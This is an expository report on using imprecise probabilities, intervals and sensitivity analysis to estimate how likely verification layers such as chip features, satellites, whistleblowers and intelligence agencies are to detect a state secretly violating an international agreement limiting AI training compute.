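# Imprecise probabilities and sensitivity analysis for estimates of detection under AI agreements

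## What a detection probability says, and why it is uncertain for AI agreements

An imprecise probability is a range, or a set of possible probability distributions, used when the evidence is too thin to support a single number. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a conclusion changes when its inputs change. Both are useful for judging a system with no track record, and an international agreement limiting the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would depend on such a system. The agreement's members would want to know how likely they are to catch a party that cheats, but most of the methods of detection are new.

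In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues use "verification" to mean any process by which member states judge whether the others are complying. The Prover is the state trying to show that it complies, and the Verifier is the party that checks. A Verifier can act alone, using satellites and intelligence operations, or with the Prover's cooperation. Acting alone achieves little against rules about computation, because finding a data centre does not show what its machines are calculating. Most proposals therefore focus on the specialised chips that do the calculating, which are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. Even so, Harack and colleagues rated rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if states had adopted them in 2025, and as verifiable after five years of serious effort.

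### Six layers, mostly untested

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the fullest inventory of verification methods. It covers activity on the scale of thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months, and groups the methods into six verification layers, each a largely separate way to catch a violation.

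- **Chip security features** would make AI chips keep a trustworthy log of what they run.
- **Network taps** would copy a sample of the data passing between chips, so that the Verifier can compare it with the work the Prover declared.
- **Analog sensors** would measure power draw and other physical quantities, to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that a site did.
- **Whistleblower programmes** would give staff a protected, and perhaps paid, way to report a violation.
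- **Interviews** would put staff in front of inspectors who look for inconsistencies in their accounts.
- **National intelligence** agencies would search for evidence through human sources, intercepted communications and cyber operations.

Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies on this list "have yet to be built or stress-tested". They expect that a determined state could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. The record of hardware security supports this expectation. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a security component with a high official certification. Taps and sensors avoid some of the chips' own weaknesses, but they provide only indirect evidence of a chip's behaviour, so a small violation could fall within their margin of error.

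The three layers that depend on people need little new technology, and states have long experience with all of them. But it is unclear how well they work against this kind of violation, because that depends on how many accomplices the violator needs and how loyal they are. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, so an ordinary project of this size includes many people who could leak. A state that intends to cheat would choose a smaller, better-vetted group, and that group can shrink further as AI systems take over more of the research.

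### A violation, a size and a time

A detection probability is the chance that a stated violation, of a stated size, is detected within a stated time. The number has no meaning unless all three are specified. For example, "the regime has a 70% chance of detecting cheating" could refer to enormous secret data centres or to small ones, and how good the regime is depends on which.

Nuclear inspectors have long stated detection probabilities for a specific violation within a specific time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), gives as an example of a performance target the probability of detecting the diversion of one "significant quantity" of nuclear material within a given period. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The period depends on how fast the state could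 turn the material into weapon components, which takes about 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal but 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. An alarm after two months would be early enough for low-enriched uranium but too late for plutonium metal. The 2001 paper *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the longest acceptable delay the critical time.

The effect of size follows from the formula that the IAEA uses to plan random checks. Suppose a store holds N items, inspectors check n of them at random, and the violator must tamper with D items to obtain the amount it wants. If inspectors always recognise a tampered item when they check it, then approximately

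detection probability = 1 − (1 − n/N)^D.

If inspectors check 20 of 100 items, the probability of detection is 0.20 when the violator tampers with one item, 0.67 when it tampers with five and 0.89 when it tampers with ten. The same arithmetic would apply to Baker and colleagues' proposal to check the locations of random samples of AI chips.

A complete answer is therefore a curve showing the detection probability for each amount diverted. *Stochastic Approaches for Calculating and Aggregating Detection Probabilities for Nuclear Material Diversion* (2021) describes a simulation that calculates such a curve from typical IAEA inspection data. The curve covers diversions from zero to two significant quantities, in steps of 0.01 significant quantities for bulk material.

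AI has no counterpart to the 8 kilograms. The natural unit of size is the H100-equivalent, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, but the number of units that matters falls each year as more efficient algorithms achieve the same dangerous capability with fewer chips. A detection probability calculated for last year's worrying violation may therefore be too high for this year's smaller one. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, even the nuclear numbers were provisional at first. An advisory group proposed them in 1977 as guidelines for planning and evaluation, and the agency accepted them on those terms.

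### False alarms

Every detection probability comes with a false-alarm rate, the chance that the regime reports a violation when there is none. A Verifier that raised the alarm every day would detect every violation, but its alarms would not help anyone tell whether a violation had occurred.

The detection probability and the false-alarm rate usually rise together. Nuclear accountants compare the material that should be in a plant with the material they measure, and measurement error means the two amounts rarely match, even when nothing has been stolen. If the accountants raise an alarm whenever the difference exceeds two standard deviations of the measurement error, a plant with no theft sets off an alarm about 4.6% of the time. Raising the limit to three standard deviations cuts that to about 0.3%, but it also makes theft harder to detect. If a thief removes an amount equal to three standard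 deviations, and errors follow the normal distribution that the IAEA traditionally assumes, the lower limit detects the theft 84% of the time and the higher limit only 50%. Someone has to choose the limit, and readers can't see that choice if a detection probability is quoted without its false-alarm rate.

### Chance and ignorance

A detection probability of 0.5 can describe two different situations. In the first, a monitoring device examines a random sample of a data centre's traffic each month and has an even chance of catching an ongoing violation each time, independently of the other months. In the second, the violator may have found a flaw that defeats the device completely. The device catches the violation in the first month if the violator has not found such a flaw, and never catches it otherwise. The Verifier does not know whether the violator has found one and considers both possibilities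 equally likely.

After one month, each device has a 0.50 probability of having caught the violation. After six months, the probability is 1 − 0.5^6, or about 0.98, for the first device but still 0.50 for the second. Repetition reduces aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world. When every month's result depends on the same unknown fact, however, repetition does not reduce epistemic uncertainty, which here is ignorance of the true detection rate. The IAEA makes a loosely similar distinction between random measurement error, which repeated measurements reduce, and systematic error, which they do not.

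A further weakness of the second situation is that nothing supported the "fifty-fifty". The Verifier had no record of past attempts, and a colleague's estimate of 10% or 80% would have been just as hard to refute. This is a case of deep uncertainty, in which the evidence does not support one probability distribution or the parties cannot agree on one.

Estimates for AI agreements have both defects. No state has yet tried to cheat such an agreement, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a detection rate. A test against a cooperative engineer would give some evidence, but a hostile state can rehearse on its own copies of the equipment and then use only the attacks that worked. The parties also have different information. The Prover may know of a chip flaw unknown to the Verifier, and each has reasons to keep what it knows secret. Researchers have nonetheless published numerical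 estimates, which may or may not be well grounded.

### How much detection is enough

A regime does not have to catch every violation to prevent one. It has to make cheating a bad bet. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the condition for an arms-control treaty. Set the value of complying at zero. A state that violates the treaty gains G if it escapes detection and loses L if the inspectors catch it. If the detection probability is p, the state can expect

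(1 − p)G − pL

from cheating. Cheating stops paying when this falls below zero, which happens when

p > G / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. It is 0.5 when L = G and 0.25 when L = 3G. Avenhaus applies the same reasoning to ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, where a passenger does equally well by paying or dodging the fare when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. If the fine is twenty times the fare, the threshold is one check in twenty journeys.

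False alarms raise the threshold because they impose losses on compliant states too. If a compliant state loses F from each false alarm and false alarms occur at rate α, the condition becomes p > (G + αF) / (G + L). With L = 3G, F = G and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.275. False alarms also change the Verifier's incentives. A Verifier confident that the other side is complying would rather skip inspections, since they could produce only embarrassing mistakes, but skipping them gives the other side a strong incentive to cheat. Avenhaus shows that compliance becomes stable again if the Verifier credibly commits in advance to a suitable false-alarm rate and always inspects.

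The formula is simple because it leaves a lot out. It treats G and L as known, although a secret lead in AI might be worth almost anything to the state that gained it. If G were nine times L, the threshold would be 0.9. L depends on how the other parties would respond to a detection, whether with sanctions, export controls or abandoning the agreement themselves. The formula also assumes that the violator considers only average gains and losses, with no special fear of disaster. Finally, deterrence depends on the violator's own estimate of p, so a state that overestimates its ability to avoid detection may cheat even when the regime would very probably catch it.

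### An illustrative regime

We use an invented example to compare methods on the same numbers. In it, an agreement forbids large training runs without approval. The violation is an unapproved six-month run on 10,000 H100-equivalents, and detection counts only if it comes before the run ends.

A state can violate the illustrative agreement by misusing a data centre it has declared (route A) or by building a hidden one (route B). Each route is exposed to only some of the four detection layers. Each point estimate, a single number given for an uncertain quantity, is the midpoint of its interval.

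| Layer (illustrative) | Detection interval | Point estimate | Route A: declared data centre | Route B: hidden data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.50 | meets it | does not |
| Network taps | 0.20 to 0.90 | 0.55 | meets it | does not |
| Whistleblower programmes | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.35 | meets it | meets it |
| National intelligence | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.50 | does not | meets it |

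The widths of these intervals follow from the arguments above, but none of the figures is based on measurement. Chip features have the widest interval because they would show the Verifier almost everything if secure and almost nothing if the violator had broken them. National intelligence has the narrowest because agencies have decades of practice but are not certain to succeed. Each interval means only that the true detection probability could lie anywhere between its ends, not that the middle is more likely than the edges.

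Matching layers to routes is also a simplification. In Baker and colleagues' design, a full version of each layer would cover both declared and hidden data centres. The layers in the illustrative regime are partial, so each route has its own defences. This separation matters because a rational violator picks the route where it is least likely to be caught. Strong monitoring of declared sites therefore gives little protection if hidden ones are easy to build. Baker and colleagues note an exception, in which a state spreads small violations across several routes.

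How the layers on one route combine depends on whether they tend to fail together, but even for a single layer, the midpoint of an interval doesn't show how wide the interval is. Chip features and national intelligence both have a point estimate of 0.50, but the interval for chip features is more than twice as wide. Suppose the loss from being caught is three times the gain, so that the deterrence threshold is 0.25. Each of the four layers would then deter a violator on its own if judged by its point estimate, but only national intelligence would if judged by the lower end of its interval.

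## How well grounded the existing estimates are

The intervals in the illustrative regime are not based on measurements. Most of the published figures that might seem suitable to replace them describe quantities other than detection probabilities: the smallest data centre that satellites can recognise, the number of AI chips that smugglers have brought into China, the share of the world's computing power that a state could hide, and the number of chips that inspectors would have to examine.

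### Satellites and the 10-megawatt limit

A state that takes route B has to hide a building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts (MW), enough power for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The violation in the illustrative regime is exactly at this threshold.

Their physical argument is that cooling equipment makes larger data centres easier to spot. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat, which operators remove with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Yet it needs only about 2,000 square metres of space. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, operators can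 use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals and hotels. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

The empirical evidence is thinner and comes from one open-source classifier, a program for recognising data centres that Joshua Clymer released in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed four sites, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten add that it missed every site below 10 MW, so the sample contained only four sites that small and none between 3.2 and 10 MW. A limit of 4 MW would therefore fit the data as well as one of 10 MW, and the choice of 10 rests on the argument about cooling.

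Four misses are also weak evidence of how often satellites would overlook a small data centre. A classifier that recognised half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The perfect score above 10 MW is similarly hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten give the percentage but not the number of sites. If there were ten sites, a classifier with a true success rate of 74% would recognise them all about one time in twenty. If there were fifty, a classifier with a true success rate of 94% would do so about as often.

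They also do not report how often the classifier mistook another building for a data centre. In a country with a million candidate buildings, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false leads. Electricity records would not easily distinguish these from data centres, since cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw a steady load day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using satellites as a first filter and confirming what they find with other methods.

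The largest gap is concealment. The 10 MW limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide the data centre, but a violator would. For example, a violator could put the machines inside a large factory, where cooling towers would attract less attention because they are common on large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten list active concealment as "under-investigated" and do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They also note that their limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open research suggests. The evidence could therefore overstate the chance of detecting a violator who hides well, or understate the chance of detection by a Verifier with better tools. It does not justify narrowing the illustrative interval of 0.30 to 0.70 for national intelligence.

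### Counting smuggled chips

A hidden data centre needs chips that the Verifier does not know about. The closest thing to a real record of states or companies acquiring such chips is the smuggling of AI chips into China, to which the United States has restricted exports since October 2022. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

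The estimate draws on two kinds of evidence. The first, diversion evidence, comes mostly from indictments and investigative journalism and shows chips leaving legitimate supply chains. The known allegations total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion. In the other, journalists found that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are not necessarily in China, so Epoch AI's researchers allow for anywhere from none to all of them having gone there.

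Resale evidence comes from the market for banned chips inside China. Reporters who investigated it in 2024 found between 70 and 100 vendors. The researchers estimate that each vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, almost a sixtyfold range, and multiply this by the number of vendors. They then scale up the result to account for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

Both calculations use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total, and the spread of the totals gives the final interval. This is a good way to carry uncertainty through a calculation, but someone must first choose a probability distribution for each input, and the simulation cannot correct a poor choice.

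The diversion estimate depends mostly on one such choice, the share of smuggling assumed to have come to light. The researchers divide the quantity that reached China in the known cases by this share. If that quantity is 150,000 H100-equivalents, the total is about 190,000 for a share of 80%, 600,000 for 25% and 1.5 million for 10%. The published estimate runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of about 530,000, so uncertainty about this share could account for nearly all of the width of that range.

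Nobody has measured that share, although it is the closest figure in the literature to a detection rate for secret AI computing. Epoch AI uses a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, and says that evidence from tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%) influenced the choice. A note in the same report gives the interval as 10% to 60%. The difference has a modest effect on the total, but it shows that the evidence only loosely constrains the share.

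The combined interval also looks more certain than the two estimates behind it. Resale evidence gives a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million, and the researchers average simulated totals from the resale and diversion approaches, with more weight on diversion. The lower end of the result, 290,000, is higher than that of either estimate, because a very low total from one approach is usually averaged with a more ordinary total from the other. Averaging is reasonable if both approaches are sound and their errors are unrelated. However, both use some of the same press reports, and if one approach is badly wrong, averaging it with the other does not make the answer more certain.

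The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published an earlier estimate before the large indictments. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS simulated two routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud providers as fronts, buy chips in larger quantities and re-export some of them. Epoch AI now estimates 66,000 to 440,000 chips for the same year, with a median of 169,000. The medians are close, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI took the structure and several inputs of its resale model from CNAS's model.

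Even a perfect count of smuggled chips would not give a detection probability for the illustrative violation. The smuggling estimate counts a shipment as detected whenever it comes to light, and catching a repeat offender can reveal shipments from years earlier. Under the illustrative agreement, the Verifier has to find the violation before a six-month training run ends. Chip vendors also have to attract customers, which makes them visible to reporters, whereas a government buying for its own secret project would not need to advertise. The share of smuggling that comes to light may therefore overstate how often such a project would be detected.

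### How much computing power a state could hide

Forecasts for a future agreement instead estimate how much computing power could escape a well-run inspection system. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an agreement between the United States and China to control AI chips jointly. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

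Readers discussing the scenario online quote an estimate from its supplement on covert projects. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, and both sides acted competently, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% (80% interval) of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the scenario, gives a related figure: the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors would find the rest through manufacturers' customer records.

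The 98.5% figure is a share of chips, not the probability of catching a cheat. If a state has put the other 1.5% into one secret data centre, finding all the rest does not reveal it. Even a much smaller untraced share could allow a large violation. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A regime that traced 99.9% of that stock would miss about 22,000, more than twice as many as the training run in the illustrative violation would use.

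The meaning of the percentage also depends on whose chips it covers. Astral Codex Ten first applies 98.5% to all existing chips, but later makes a different claim, that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips in monitored sites. On Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's computing power and a third of China's, which implies that China had about 9% of the world total. If the untraced 1.5% were all in China, they would be about a sixth of its computing power, and only five-sixths would be in monitored sites. China's share may be different by the time of any agreement, but the two percentages would match only if China's share of untraced chips equaled its share of all chips.

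Present-day tracing falls well short of 98.5%. Koopmanschap and Barten cite public data in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, have a known corporate owner. Knowing the owner does not always reveal where the chips are, and a public catalogue of the largest data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the organisation that compiled the catalogue as acknowledging that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases. The organisation adds that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power. Clymer's classifier recognised every site in its sample at a tenth of that size, but recognising a data centre in a satellite image is easier than knowing where to look for one.

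Governments with inspectors and access to sales records could certainly do better than outside researchers. Any estimate of how much better is a forecast, because no government has yet used these powers for this purpose, and it depends on the assumption that governments would use them competently. The record of export controls gives some reason to doubt that. CNAS describes the US agency that enforces them as under-resourced and says its budget fell in real terms while its duties grew.

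### What a 90% sample detects

Estimates of detection through inspection of declared chips have a firmer mathematical basis. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) asked whether inspecting AI chips would cost more than states already accept for nuclear inspections. He assumed a world with 2.5 billion relevant chips, far more than existed, and a serious violation that needs between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. He calculated that inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90% probability of detection.

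Baker's formula treats each examined chip as an independent random draw from all the chips. If N is the total number of chips, M the number in the violation and p the desired probability, the number to examine is approximately

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N).

For M = 10,000, this gives about 580,000 chips, or 0.023% of the total. This is enough because a random sample of that size contains 2.3 of the violator's chips on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 10%. The number needed is proportional to the total, so with the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, inspectors would need to examine only about 4,650 chips for the same chance of catching a violation involving 10,000, or about 460 for one involving 100,000.

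Baker's 90% is a sampling probability, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the violator's chips. It equals the detection probability only if inspectors always recognise such a chip when they examine it. That may be a fair assumption when they are checking whether a chip is where its owner says it is, since they can read its serial number. It is much less safe when they are checking for tampering with the chip's security features, because the tampering may be designed to pass their test.

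As with repeated monitoring of a data centre, a larger sample makes up for a weak test only if the test's failures are independent. Suppose the test catches 30% of the tampered chips it examines and misses the rest at random. A sample with a 90% chance of including at least one tampered chip would then have a 50% chance of detecting tampering. Sampling ten times as many chips would raise that to 99.9%.

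Now suppose that the violator has one method of tampering, which fools the test on either every chip or none. The detection probability is then the sampling probability multiplied by the chance that the test works. If that chance could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.95, a range invented to illustrate the effect, the detection probability is between 27% and 86%, and a larger sample barely helps.

| Chance that the test works | Test fails at random on each chip | One method fools the test on every chip | Same method, ten times the sample |
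|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 50% | 27% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 89% | 86% | 95% |

A state that cheats would probably rely on a single method, since it can rehearse on its own chips until it finds one that seems to work. The money for examining more chips would then be better spent on trying to defeat the test before the violator does. If experts could show that the test works with probability at least 0.80, the lower end of the range would rise from 27% to 72%, while examining every chip in the world would raise it only to 30%.

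Sampling also cannot find undeclared chips. Inspectors draw their sample from declared chips, so the 90% applies only to tampering at declared sites or to chips that have left them. Baker proposes other checks for chips made in secret, including monitoring chip factories and searching for undeclared data centres, but the sampling formula does not measure how well those checks work. He describes his figures as rough calculations that readers should not treat as robust predictions, and they work well for his original purpose of comparing costs.

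### Layers judged only in words

For most of the other layers, the literature offers verbal judgements rather than numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a combination of cameras, network and power measurements, chip features and repeated calculations as "technically sufficient" to prevent violations at monitored sites, but they do not estimate how often a violator would defeat it. Their confidence rests largely on inspectors' ability, as a last resort, to have the whole site shut down if they remain unsure. This option would stop a violation the inspectors suspected but not one they had missed, so it provides no detection probability for network taps or chip features in the illustrative regime.

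Baker calls some layers of his proposed system "highly reliable", meaning that they appear capable of detecting each attempted violation with a probability of at least 90%. He says only that the other layers have a significant chance of detecting violations, which one reader might take to mean 20% and another 70%.

He supports these judgements with the record of nuclear arms control, where the strongest system for each type of treaty has had no known major failure. The record is encouraging, but it includes at most a few known attempts at serious violations. If there were three, a system that catches only half of all violations would still have had a one-in-eight chance of catching them all. The record also omits any violation that nobody discovered. An older system for inspecting nuclear sites failed repeatedly because it concentrated on declared facilities and missed secret ones.

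The evidence on how well national intelligence agencies find hidden facilities has a similar gap. Baker identifies four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them, Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason the investigation began. In the fourth, Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. These cases suggest that a Verifier would depend heavily on intelligence agencies to find a hidden data centre. But they can't show what share of hidden facilities the agencies find, because no one knows how many there were.

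Whistleblower programmes in other fields have produced plenty of data, but those data also don't directly give a detection probability. CNAS recommends modelling a programme for chip smuggling on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Because an informant receives between 10% and 30% of the penalty, those payments imply penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. This is good evidence that rewards persuade some people to come forward. To estimate a detection probability, an analyst would also need to know how many frauds had potential informants who stayed silent, and then judge whether staff on a secret government project, who might face prison for talking, would be as willing to speak as bank employees.

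## Intervals, sets of probabilities and probability boxes

The published evidence contains no detection probability for any layer of the illustrative regime, so this report has to keep using invented intervals, such as 0.10 to 0.60 for whistleblower programmes. Users need to know exactly what such an interval means, because a confidence interval or the range of a distribution is written the same way but means something else.

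### Lower and upper probability

The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that the evidence allows, and the upper probability is the largest. For detection by whistleblowers in the illustrative regime, these are 0.10 and 0.60. They also fix the bounds for the opposite event, because a violation is either detected or not:

upper probability of escape = 1 − lower probability of detection.

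The probability that the violation escapes the whistleblowers is therefore between 0.40 and 0.90.

The two numbers come from a credal set, the set of all probability distributions that the evidence allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each have a complete and precise set of opinions. The lower and upper probabilities of an event are the lowest and highest probabilities that any member gives it.

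The intervals leave out some of the information in the committee's opinions. Suppose the members' probabilities of detection within six months range from 0.10 to 0.60, and each member treats the second six months as an independent repeat of the first. Their probabilities of detection within twelve months then range from 0.19 to 0.84. Every member thinks detection is more likely within twelve months than within six, but the two intervals overlap, so someone who saw only the intervals might think it could be less likely.

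### Prices for a bet, or an indeterminate belief

In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), Peter Walley explained the bounds in terms of betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a whistleblower exposes the violation in time and nothing otherwise. The lower probability is the highest price a person would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price they would accept for it. With an interval of 0.10 to 0.60, the person buys at 10 cents or less, sells at 60 cents or more, and does not trade at prices in between.

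In the older theory, Bruno de Finetti assumed that a person who would not buy a bet at some price would be happy to sell it at that price, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains. The buying and selling prices must then be the same number, which is an ordinary probability.

Isaac Levi (1974) instead treated the interval as part of the belief itself. He distinguished two reasons why a person might fail to give an exact probability. The person may have an exact degree of belief but be unable to identify or state it accurately, which Levi called imprecision. Or the person may have no exact degree of belief, which he called indeterminacy. The difference affects how a Verifier should spend its money. A more skilful interview would narrow a chip-security expert's interval if the expert is imprecise in Levi's sense, but if the expert's belief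 is indeterminate, only new evidence would narrow it, such as the result of an attempt to break the chip.

Each interval in the illustrative regime has a simpler interpretation, as bounds on a true but unknown detection probability. The arithmetic is the same under all of these interpretations, but this one assumes that a stable detection rate exists. That assumption is doubtful for a whistleblower programme, whose success depends on whom the violator recruits.

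### Coherence

Several bounds written down one at a time may not fit together. Walley's coherence conditions test whether they do, and they apply to any bet, not only to tickets that pay $1. If E(f) is the highest price that a person would pay for a bet f, the person's prices are coherent when

- E(f) is at least the smallest amount that f can pay,
- E(f + g) is at least E(f) + E(g) for any two bets f and g, and
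- E(λf) = λE(f) for any positive number λ.

The conditions assume that the person values each extra dollar equally and neither seeks nor avoids risk. Under the second condition, two bets together are worth at least the total the person would pay for them separately. They can be worth more because one bet may pay out exactly when the other does not.

The worst failure of coherence is a guaranteed loss. Suppose an official would pay 65 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on detection and 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on escape. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the official spends $1.10 to receive $1. No probability distribution gives detection at least 0.65 and escape at least 0.45, so the credal set defined by these prices is empty.

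In a milder failure, nobody can exploit the prices, but one bound is weaker than the other bounds imply. Suppose the official gives a lower probability of 0.20 that a whistleblower exposes the violation first, 0.30 that an intelligence agency finds it first, and 0.40 that one or the other happens. Every distribution that satisfies the first two bounds puts the probability of one or the other at 0.50 or more, so the third bound should be at least 0.50.

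The envelope theorem connects these conditions with the committee. Prices are coherent exactly when there is one set of probability distributions for which every bet's price equals its lowest average payout across the set. A single interval such as 0.10 to 0.60 always passes this test. Problems arise when different experts give bounds for related events, as they would for an agreement with several layers.

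### Confidence intervals

Suppose testers stage 20 violations and whistleblowers expose seven of them. The standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.59 for the detection probability, which looks similar to the illustrative interval of 0.10 to 0.60.

The 95% means that if testers repeated the whole series of 20 many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The illustrative interval has no such percentage and only excludes rates below 0.10 and above 0.60. A confidence interval also accounts only for random variation in the test results. With 70 detections in 200 staged violations, it would narrow to between 0.28 and 0.42, but if staff found it easier to report a staged violation than a real one, the detection rate for real violations could still be below 0.28.

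*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories by Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), similarly distinguishes rigorous bounds, which are certain to hold if their inputs do, from statistical ones. It also warns that people who set ranges by judgement make them too narrow. In the psychological studies it cites, ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it 20% to 45% of the time. An interval based on expert opinion alone may therefore need to be wider than the experts suggest.

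### A distribution over the unknown rate

Many analysts would treat the unknown rate as random and give it a probability distribution. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, collected about 370 candidate publications and found that probabilistic methods still predominate. They mention imprecise probabilities and p-boxes as useful when ignorance is severe, but leave them out of their main classification because their review focuses on methods in common operational use.

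The simplest choice for the whistleblower programme is a uniform distribution, which treats every rate from 0.10 to 0.60 as equally likely. The interval is 0.50 wide, so the density is 2. The probability that whistleblowers expose one violation is the average rate:

∫ p × 2 dp, from p = 0.10 to p = 0.60, = 0.60² − 0.10² = 0.35.

The answer no longer shows the spread. A uniform distribution from 0.30 to 0.40 also gives exactly 0.35, and so does certainty that the rate is 0.35. Averaging over a set of probabilities, with any distribution, reduces the set to one number, and someone who decides based on that number is using an ordinary precise probability.

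The spread matters again when several violations share the same unknown rate. If a state cheats ten times, the chance that the whistleblowers miss all ten is 5.7% under the uniform distribution and 1.3% with a rate fixed at 0.35. But an agreement on AI may need to catch the first violation, and the two analysts give the same probability of detection for a single violation.

Ryan Martin's *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) describes another problem with distributions over an unknown rate, which arises when analysts derive them from data without real prior information. The false confidence theorem, which Balch and colleagues published in 2019, shows that any such method will tend to give high probability to some false hypotheses. A trivial example is the hypothesis that the detection rate is not extremely close to 0.35. Any smooth distribution gives this a probability close to 1, even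 if the true rate is exactly 0.35. Martin argues that the problem also affects hypotheses that look ordinary. The theorem does not identify which ones, so it gives analysts a reason to check a method's error rates but does not prove that a particular estimate is misleading.

### Dempster–Shafer belief functions

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory that also gives a lower and an upper number for each event. A Dempster–Shafer structure divides a total probability of 1 among sets of outcomes, rather than among single outcomes as an ordinary distribution does. An analyst might assign 0.10 to "exposed", 0.40 to "escapes" and the remaining 0.50 to "one or the other", because half of the evidence does not distinguish between them.

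The belief in an event is the total mass assigned to sets that lie entirely within it, and the plausibility is the total mass assigned to sets that overlap with it. Here the belief in exposure is 0.10 and the plausibility is 0.60, the same numbers as before.

Credal sets are more general. Every belief function is the lower envelope of some credal set, but some credal sets have lower probabilities that no belief function can reproduce. Belief functions must satisfy, for any events A and B,

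Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B).

Two layers break this rule if each has a 0.50 chance of success and the dependence between them is unknown. The lower probability that at least one succeeds is 0.50, and the lower probability that both do is 0, so the rule would require 0.50 to be at least 1. Belief functions are still convenient for recording evidence that doesn't distinguish between some outcomes. Dempster's rule for combining evidence from different sources is the most controversial part of the theory, but an analyst can use belief functions without it.

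### The argument from evidence

Imprecise probabilities are harder to work with than single numbers, so their supporters need to show that they are worth the trouble. The main argument has three premises:

1. A belief should be no more definite than the evidence for it.
2. The evidence about an untested layer does not pick out one detection probability.
3. A single probability is more definite than evidence of that kind.

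It follows that the right belief about an untested layer is the whole set of probabilities that the evidence does not exclude. James Joyce (2010) defends this conclusion, saying that imprecise beliefs "are the proper response to unspecific evidence". Adam Elga quotes this passage in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, but rejects the conclusion because of an argument about bets.

An example with two coins supports the first premise. One has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has ever tossed the other or knows whether it is biased. A precise probability of heads is 0.5 for both. Joyce says that the balance of evidence is the same for both coins but its weight is different, and that a good description of belief should show this. The equal point estimates for chip features and national intelligence leave out the same difference. The argument requires only that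 beliefs should sometimes be as indefinite as the evidence.

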